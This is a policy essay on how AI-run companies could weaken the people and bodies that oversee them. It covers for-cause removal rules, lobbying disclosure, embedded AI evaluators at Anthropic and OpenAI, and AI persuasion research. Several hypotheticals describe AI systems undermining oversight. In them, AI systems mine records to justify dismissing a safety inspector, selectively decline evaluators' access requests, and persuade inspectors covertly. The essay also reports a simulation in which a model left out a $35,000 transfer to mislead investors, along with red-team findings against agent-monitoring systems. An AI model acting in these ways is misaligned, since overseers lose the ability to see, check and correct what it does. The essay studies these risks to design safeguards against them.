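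European Union law still protects many overseers who enforce the law against companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, each member state has an authority that investigates how companies and public bodies use personal data, and can fine them. A government may dismiss a member of the authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. The state must also give the authority enough money and staff, and a separate public budget. The reasoning of *Slaughter* would apply to an American agency with the same powers to investigate and punish.

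The EU's Court of Justice has enforced this independence against a government that presented an early removal as a reorganization. In 2012, Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The court ruled in 2014 that ending the term early broke EU law, because an authority under threat of early removal might begin to comply with the government in advance. The ruling came more than two years after the commissioner had left and did not return him to office.

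In 2019 the same court reviewed the evidence behind a removal. Latvia's anti-corruption agency had barred the central bank's governor from his duties on suspicion of bribery. The court annulled the ban because Latvia had not shown enough evidence of serious misconduct. The court therefore examined whether the alleged cause had a basis in fact, the question that *Cook* left for later. EU law gives central bank governors the right to bring such cases to the Court of Justice, whereas a national data protection official would normally start in a national court.

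### What these rules assume

A for-cause rule restricts the president or minister no matter who complained, so the answer to the first of the four questions is that the influencer can be anyone. The company can also give information, political support or money to the third party instead of the overseer, and rules on gifts to inspectors don't apply to that.

The answer to the third question differs between the two channels. The threat of dismissal matters only to an overseer who wants to keep the job, while a budget cut also works on an overseer that wants nothing. For example, software that read the plant's sensors for the agency would read fewer of them if the agency couldn't pay for the computing. For-cause protection would not cover the software, since the agency could cancel the contract or switch products without dismissing anyone.

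The rules bind the government, so they would work as well against complaints from an AI-run company as against any others. But they depend on people, such as the minister who has to put a reason in writing or the legislator who reads the notice. If those people mostly approve what an AI system drafts for them, the safeguard weakens, even if the company has done nothing unusual.

### Lobbying and campaign spending by an AI-run company

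The plant's owner had influence with the legislator partly because 600 voters worked there. An AI-run plant with 20 employees would have less, so it would probably rely more on information and money. US law lets companies use both, mainly on condition that they disclose it.

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company with in-house lobbyists to register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, the threshold since 2025. It must then report the issues it lobbied on, which institutions it contacted and roughly how much it spent. But the act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" who is paid to make more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying. US courts normally read "individual" as a human being.

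Suppose the plant's AI system writes to every member of the budget committee each week with a tailored analysis of the inspection agency's spending, and a director approves the letters in ten minutes. On a literal reading of the act, the company has no lobbyist and need not register, because the system isn't an individual and the director spends far less than 20% of her time on lobbying. Software could also keep the cost of a large campaign below the spending threshold. This is an inference from the act's wording, and a court might decide otherwise, for example by treating the people who supply and direct the system as the lobbyists.

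**Campaign money.** Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates for federal office. Since *Citizens United* (2010), however, they may spend unlimited amounts on their own advertising for or against a candidate if they don't coordinate it with a campaign. They may also give to independent political committees that do the same. A company that spends more than $250 a year on such advertising must report it to the Federal Election Commission, and someone must certify, under penalty of perjury, whether the spending was independent.

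These rules also cover an AI-run company, but the certificate assumes that the person signing it knows whether anyone coordinated with the campaign. If the company's AI system exchanged messages with a campaign's system about which districts needed advertising, the director who signed might truthfully say that she knew of no contact. The company could still face a civil penalty for an unlawful contribution, but a criminal case requires a knowing and willful violation, which again raises the problem of finding human intent in an AI system's actions.

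Foreign nationals may not take part in a US company's decisions about election spending. This rule assumes that one can identify the decision-makers and check their nationality. If a US company lets a foreign supplier's AI system choose which candidates to support, it is unclear whether the supplier has taken part. The company's human directors could remove the doubt by making the choice themselves.

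A company can already avoid some disclosure by giving to a nonprofit that doesn't publish its donors. AI systems would make it easier to split such gifts and time them to coincide with budget votes. The source of the money matters less to the inspector than to an auditor who has to guess which client is rewarding him, because her agency loses its funding whether or not she learns who asked for the cut.

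### When the overseen agency keeps the records

An AI-run government agency could influence its overseer without any politician's help. The following case is invented, and its conclusions are inferences. A public agency runs the chemical plant, and the inspector works in the agency's small safety office. AI systems do most of the agency's paperwork. They draft the yearly budget request, the staffing plan and every employee's performance review, and senior officials approve the drafts. Nobody has told the systems to get rid of the inspector, but they have a production target, and her shutdowns count against it.

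The budget request might propose 12 inspections a year instead of 20, on the grounds that second visits rarely find anything. The staffing plan might merge her post with another. Abolishing a post is a reorganization rather than a dismissal for fault, so usually nobody has to state a cause. Hungary's government may have hoped to benefit from this distinction. Both proposals could look reasonable to an official with 300 pages to approve.

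For-cause protection covers her dismissal, but it guards mainly against a superior who wants an official gone and has no good reason. It works partly because reasons are hard to find. A system that holds every expense claim, travel log and timesheet can find one easily. Suppose it checks for 40 kinds of minor breach, such as a wrong mileage figure or a visit logged on the wrong day, and a careful employee has a 5% chance of committing each one in a given year. If the breaches are independent of each other, the chance that she has committed at least one is

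1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

So the system could find a true fault in the records of about 87% of careful employees. It could single out the inspector by examining her records more closely than her colleagues', which it might do simply because her name appears in so many reports about lost production.

The accusation against Cook shows how records can provide a stated cause for removing an official without any complaint about the official's work. Talking Points Memo, an outlet openly critical of Trump, describes the housing official's use of mortgage records against the president's perceived opponents as a common tactic (*Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). The comparison is only partial, because the Federal Reserve does not oversee the housing agency and because people made the accusation.

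#### What existing reviews would catch

Under US civil-service law, an agency that wants to dismiss a permanent employee for misconduct must normally give her 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, and at least seven days to answer. She can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where the agency must prove its case. These steps should expose a false entry in the travel log if she can obtain the original data.

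A true entry is harder to contest. Her best argument would be that the agency does not dismiss others for the same fault, since the board considers whether a penalty is consistent with other employees' penalties. If 87% of her colleagues have similar faults on record and only she faces dismissal, she should have a strong case. But the agency's systems hold her colleagues' records, and she would need to know which comparison to ask for.

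If the agency accuses her of poor performance instead, it must judge her by standards it gave her in advance, which limits its search for faults. But it needs less evidence than in a misconduct case, and the board can't replace the dismissal with a milder penalty. Her protection therefore depends largely on who wrote the standards, because a system that drafted them could include the number of days that production stops after an inspection.

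Whistleblower law seems to offer more protection. An ordinary federal employee who is dismissed after disclosing a danger to public safety can win without proving that anyone meant to punish her, if the disclosure contributed to the dismissal and the agency can't show that it would have dismissed her anyway. But employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that an official acted in reprisal, if they made the disclosure in the normal course of their work. Many overseers have that kind of job, and the inspector may too. If the official who signed her dismissal never thought about the valve and sincerely believed the record, she would struggle to prove reprisal, even if the system had searched the record because of her shutdowns.

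A test for pretext has the same weakness. The majority in *Cook* asked whether the stated cause shows real unfitness or merely an effort to install a "more congenial" replacement. A court that looks only at the official's motive will find an honest one. It would have to ask why the system examined the inspector's records so closely, and to answer that it would need the system's instructions and search logs as well as the inspector's file.

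The appeals board has also lost some of its independence. The dissent in *Slaughter* listed it among the bodies likely to lose for-cause protection, so the inspector might have to challenge one part of the government before officials whom the president can dismiss.

An agency could prevent much of this by keeping the safety office's personnel records and budget request out of systems that the plant's managers control. It could also require the same search of every employee's records before using the results against one of them. Reviewers could then compare the inspector's wrong mileage figure with any errors in other employees' records.

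## Independence rules for evaluators working inside AI companies

Some of the newest rules protecting overseers are in contracts between AI companies and their outside evaluators. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal models or records. No law required this, so the evaluators have only the protections that both sides agreed to.

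People still run both companies, but AI does much of the work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's research from August to October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The contracts are therefore an early example of the rules people write for a partly automated organization.

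### What the companies agreed to

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay at length. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

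In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The six evaluators use company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

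One of the others is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

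OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
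- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is monitoring and debugging training runs. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. It comes with a checklist to fill in for each evaluation. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the people who wrote the standard are largely the people it binds. The forum also published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has gathered more than 200 signatures.

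### The terms by channel

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. The table combines that agreement's terms with terms from the other texts. The AEF-1 clauses come from a critical review, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

| Term | What the texts provide | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and cooling-off | AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff also work for the company or a direct competitor. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. | Future employment |
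| Personal ties | AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. | Personal familiarity |
| Payment | The forum's letter rules out rewards that depend on findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic pays Accenture. | Fees |
| Equity | Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. | Fees |
| Staff approval | OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. | Removal |
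| Access | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. | None of the five |
| Redaction | Both companies can have non-public information taken out of reports. | None of the five |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. | None of the five |
| Termination | Transluce's pilot runs out after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. | Removal |

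Fees get the most attention. The forum's letter also says that evaluators should not have other significant business with the company, and that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators. AEF-1 adds that the company must not have exercised organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and it covers current employment and conflicts of interest in general. OpenAI's protocols go further on employment by including cooling-off periods, although the exceptions for bank examiners show that the effect of such a period depends heavily on whom it binds.

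Protection from removal gets less attention. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But its published terms don't restrict OpenAI's reasons for ending the pilot early or declining to renew it. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, so the company helps decide who is independent enough to oversee it. Companies have a legitimate reason to vet anyone who handles their secrets, but the same power would let a company reject the strictest candidate and cite security as the reason.

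#### Money from companies and donors

Refusing payment removes only part of a company's financial influence over an evaluator. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens (units of model use), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An auditor would have to count such payments in kind toward its fee total.

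METR can afford to refuse fees because donors support it. In August, it reported around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its budget therefore depends on people outside the companies, some of whom may have an interest in how the companies do. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced links between AI investors, the charities they fund and the forum's twelve members. Staff also move between the three groups. These links show an opportunity for influence, but they do not show that a donor changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about whether the public can trust such evaluators.

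Accenture is closer to an ordinary auditor. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue, far below the 15% threshold for auditors. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, is much smaller, and the people who write the reports could depend heavily on this one client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers separating who pays from who evaluates, with a fund that collects money and distributes it to qualified evaluators. The Gujarat experiment supports that approach, at least for pollution audits.

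### Job talks during an evaluation

Bak-Coleman mainly objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. The question is whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the company, so an evaluator who left the company last month, just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier years as well. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

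While METR was assessing Anthropic this autumn, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, but METR also disclosed the talks in the assessment itself, so readers could take them into account.

Under section 208 of title 18, a US official in the same position would have had to step aside. With disclosure, the evaluator keeps working and readers must judge how the conflict affected the report, which is hard when several people wrote it and the evidence is confidential. METR also has its own test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff must write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether publishing them would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. That test could catch talks about a job, but METR applies it to itself.

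Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 also has gaps concerning competitors, relatives and donors. The standard does not expressly bar a rival AI company from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire illustrates the concern, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and it now assesses OpenAI, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls it. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

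An evaluation firm that hopes to be bought by an AI company has the same reason to be lenient as an inspector who hopes for a job there. A cooling-off period for individual employees would not prevent the sale. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which counts in Goodfire's favor.

### Access dependence

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the promise of future access. The biggest difference between these evaluators and the chemical plant inspector is that she can enter the plant whether or not the owner likes her last report. An embedded evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show, and can return only if the company agrees again. This reliance on the overseen organization for the chance to oversee it is access dependence.

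Suppose an evaluator values next year's access at 80 and expects a critical report to reduce the chance of getting it from 90% to 40%. The expected loss, L in the reporting model, is half of 80, or 40. With B at 100 and C at 20, the evaluator reports a fault only when m is above 0.6, instead of 0.2 if L were zero. The numbers are invented, but the motive is realistic for an organization that exists to study these models.

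The company can also keep m low by choosing which evidence the evaluator sees. Suppose a fault shows up in one of ten sets of training records, and the evaluator may read four. If the evaluator picks them at random, the chance of finding the fault is 40%. If the company picks them and knows where the fault is, the chance can be zero, even if the evaluator is completely fearless.

Transluce's terms address the second problem through publicity. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Refusing access then has a downside for the company because readers learn about it, but evaluators can only request records they know about.

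Short agreements make evaluators more dependent on the company for access. A six-week pilot leaves little time for familiarity to develop, but the evaluator needs a new invitation almost immediately. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment for early 2027, but had not settled the details when the pilot was announced. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of joint testing programs, recommends written access terms that last several years and cover renewal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotation to reduce familiarity across repeated engagements. The two proposals are compatible if the company commits to the evaluating organization for several years and that organization rotates its staff.

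#### Whether access has bought leniency

METR has much to lose if AI companies withdraw its access. Its list of updates includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, besides other work with the company. Yet it has published unwelcome findings and kept its access. In March, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn also found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI announced METR as an embedded assessor the following month.

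This is good evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end the relationship, but weaker evidence that access has no effect, because nobody outside METR can tell whether its staff softened a sentence or decided not to press a question. Companies may also tolerate technical criticism that helps them fix a fault but react differently to a finding that would delay a product.

METR can study some models without anyone's permission. Its list of risk assessments marks those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement". Those developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. But such testing can't show what happened during training or how a company uses unreleased models.

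### Redacted evidence

A company that can't stop an evaluator's report can still withhold the evidence it relies on. The best example so far is METR's November 5 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

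METR said in the assessment that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. That matters because the conclusion was uncertain, with a main estimate from test scores of a 1.9-times speed-up and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. An outside expert would need the redacted data to argue for a particular figure.

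Answering for Anthropic, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its policy on safe scaling, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason for secrecy if faster AI research is itself the danger, but it would also justify withholding almost any evidence about the speed of research. METR recorded the argument without endorsing it.

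The assessment still gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's own report. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, said the speedup had plausibly exceeded that factor. A separate document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

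Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that review. This right was broader than the narrow redactions it announced in October for the team with employee-like access, although METR's assessment had already begun in August. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted information.

Other agreements draw the line differently:

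- In METR's study of several companies early in 2026, each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A fact stayed secret unless the company released it.
- OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
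- OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can request redactions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone outside management will read the findings about internal models that the public won't see.

OpenAI can also ask for time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had already listed time to fix findings among its principles for outside assessors. A delay is sensible when the finding is a security hole, but harder to justify when the finding is that a model already in use behaves badly.

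### Employees who talk to evaluators

Like the plant inspector, embedded evaluators need tips from people who work on the site. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx objects that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

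OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce agrees with part of the criticism, saying its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, but he welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily.

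The approved list may have more effect because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the dismissals on October 2. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals expose the risks of letting the companies police themselves.

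A company can have good grounds to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and the accusation alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI had them. Either way, an employee who notices a problem in a training run now has to guess whether telling an evaluator would count as mishandling information. Rules on hiring, fees and equity protect the evaluator from pressure, but they don't protect the employee who would have supplied the first clue. An agreement could protect both by stating that any employee may speak privately to an embedded evaluator about safety without breaching confidentiality.

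### Comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to bank supervisors is more accurate about where they work than about what powers they have. Resident examiners work among a bank's staff, much as METR's team does at Anthropic, but the examiners' authority comes from statute.

| | Resident bank examiner | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Federal law gives it | The company grants it by agreement |
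| Records | May examine all of a bank's affairs; corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime | Sees what the agreement covers; the company can decline further requests |
| Correcting a fault | The agency can order changes, fine the bank and remove its officers | Can report the fault and recommend a change |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential, though agencies publish formal orders | Can publish conclusions, subject to redaction |
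| Ending the oversight | The bank cannot dismiss the examiner | The company can decline to renew, and perhaps stop earlier |

Gyges makes the bluntest case against the comparison, arguing that METR is too small, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally be too conflicted to audit it, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw under the same standard.

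The point about authority is correct. Anthropic has promised not to veto reports, but METR can't make it change a model or delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The point about independence is harder to judge. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its finding about the early warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic could have left that finding out. But disclosing friendships does not remove their effect, and working in the company's offices every day will probably create more of them.

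Evaluators have two advantages over bank examiners. An evaluator such as METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a company, whereas an examiner's private warnings may never reach the public. Evaluators also have no agency head whom a president can dismiss and no budget for Congress to cut, so a company can't weaken them by complaining to a politician. These advantages matter most when public criticism would hurt the company. If customers and investors don't care about the criticism, a bank examiner's power to give orders is far more useful.

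### If AI systems decided what evaluators see

Access dependence would work as well for an AI-run company as for one run by people. It doesn't require a corrupt offer or any exchange of money or jobs. Like a budget cut, it would also affect an evaluator that wanted nothing.

Suppose a company's AI system handles evaluators' requests for access to records, with instructions to be helpful and protect trade secrets. It has read everything the evaluators have published, so it can predict which records would lead to criticism. It could approve 95 requests out of 100, decline the five that matter, and truthfully cite confidentiality each time, because nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential. A human manager could do the same with enough effort, but the system could do it for every request, perhaps without any person knowing. Apollo's protection against redacting findings merely because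 they are unfavorable would be hard to enforce if no person had decided to withhold them for that reason.

A reviewer could look for a pattern in the redactions instead of a motive. If the company redacts half the evidence behind critical findings and a tenth of the evidence behind favorable ones, it should have to explain the difference. Transluce's arrangement nearly makes this possible, since one committee will receive the unredacted findings. Evaluators could also draw some records at random from a complete index, so that the company's system couldn't choose them all. The index would need protection, too. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehavior, and recommended treating the tools that record the systems' actions as critical to security.

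The published terms barely cover the tools that evaluators use for their own work. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests, but its terms don't stop it from using OpenAI's models to analyze the results, and OpenAI is paying for the computing. The independence condition in the forum's letter covers ownership, business ties, payment and editorial control. The AEF-1 clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes cover control, employment and conflicts of interest. An evaluator who used Claude to search Anthropic's records for problems would break none of these rules, even though Claude's results might be biased in Anthropic's favor.

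## Persuasion, personal pressure and mass submissions

The AI system that runs the chemical plant could also try to change the inspector's report with words alone. It could argue that the valve works, threaten to expose something about her, or flood her agency with messages. People have long done all of this, but AI systems can do it with far less time and effort. Existing law covers parts of all three channels, though much of it does not apply to an ordinary inspection.

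### How persuasive AI systems are

Persuasion lowers m, the inspector's belief that a fault exists. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further their opinions moved toward the persuader's side than the opinions of people who chatted about something non-political.

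| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to the debaters' length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were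 false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This is less reassuring for an inspection than for an election, because an inspector may sign her report the day after she reads the plant's analysis. The researchers took no measurements in the first few weeks, so an agency can't use their results to decide how long she should wait before signing.

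#### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for the topic to come up. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

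This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that steered users toward economic topics. Velez and colleagues also estimate that the brief arguments had an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who received at least one. Users in the covert chatbot group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

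The result limits what anyone can infer from the larger effects of open persuasion. If the plant's system slipped remarks about reliable valves into messages about the inspector's schedule, they would probably have little effect. However, Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect.

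#### Why inspectors may respond differently

An inspector is easier to reach than a voter because she visits the plant to discuss it. The plant's system can raise the subject at any time, and she expects it to defend the valve at length. Her situation is closer to the open conversation, which had the larger effect.

However, the participants were giving opinions about policy and lost nothing by changing their minds. The inspector has to decide whether a valve opens. She has training and maintenance records, can order a test, and may have to answer for her report if the valve fails. Knowledge seems to help a little, since the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Neither study tested trained inspectors, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

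Documents protect her only if she has time to use them. If she needs ten minutes to check a claim against the records, 12 claims take two hours and 37 take more than six. She may check a few and accept the rest, so a long answer can both lower m and raise C, the burden of reporting.

The plant's system could also mislead her without stating anything false. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for a founder who was closing his company. When an investor asked why the final payout looked low, the founder told the model to keep its reply short. The model's draft mentioned taxes and other closing costs but left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder, although the model had seen it in the company's files. In another run, the model refused to send investors the misleading figure.

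### Rules on contact, records and review

US law restricts private persuasion in some official decisions. Lawyers call a private message to a decision-maker about a pending case an ex parte communication. Section 557(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code bars any "interested person outside the agency" from sending one about the merits of a formal proceeding to an official who is likely to help decide it. An official who receives such a message must put it on the public record, or a note of what was said if it was spoken. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency may ask the party why it shouldn't lose its case.

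These provisions would work almost unchanged against an AI-run company. A corporation counts as a person under this law, and the official's duty to publish the message doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Only the penalty requires knowledge, which could be hard to prove if no human knew about the message.

But section 557(d) has two gaps, and human managers already benefit from both. It doesn't cover the inspector's visit, because it normally takes effect when an agency announces a formal hearing, and an inspector has to talk to the plant long before that. It also doesn't cover the informal procedure US agencies use to make most of their rules.

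**Records of meetings.** Some agencies have their own rules for informal contact. In many rule-making proceedings, for example, the Federal Communications Commission requires people who argue a point to its staff to file a summary. A duty to record meetings would need new wording for an AI-run plant, where the inspector might ask the system 60 short questions in a day without holding a meeting. The rule should cover every exchange, which would take little work because the exchanges already exist as text. The agency should also keep its own copy, so that the plant doesn't hold the only one.

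Such records would make misleading answers easier to find. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it. An agency could use an inspector's account and a maintenance contractor's account to ask the plant's system about the same valve, then compare the answers.

Labels would probably help less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from AI or from a human expert, even though most participants believed the label.

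**Lobbying disclosure.** The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an "individual", so a company whose software does all its lobbying may not have to register. The act's other definitions support this reading, because they list individuals separately from corporations and other organizations and also define an employee as an individual.

Congress could fix this by counting a company's contacts with officials, however it makes them. The act's definition of a lobbying contact already includes electronic messages sent on a client's behalf. Congress would also have to replace the 20% test of working time, which makes little sense for software.

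New wording would expose the owner's campaign against the agency's budget but not what the plant told the inspector. In the executive branch, the act covers mainly senior and policymaking officials, so most inspectors fall outside it. It also exempts messages to an agency about an investigation the agency is responsible for.

**Second review.** A second inspector can correct the first one's mistake no matter who caused it, so this safeguard needs no new wording. But it can fail if both inspectors rely on the same material. Suppose the plant's forty-page analysis misleads 60% of its readers. If two inspectors judge the valve independently, the chance that both are wrong is 36%. If the second inspector reads the first one's conclusions before forming her own, the chance could stay close to 60%. The re-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because college staff took their own readings.

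Reviewers also have to check some inspections that found nothing wrong. If the plant has convinced the inspector that the valve works, the inspector will not record a finding for them to review.

The experiment with slower AI systems suggests another measure, limiting the length of a company's written reply and giving the inspector time to check it. The limit would have to leave room for a real defense. These measures would not make the system harmless, since the slower AI systems were still as persuasive as coached debaters.

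### Threats against an individual overseer

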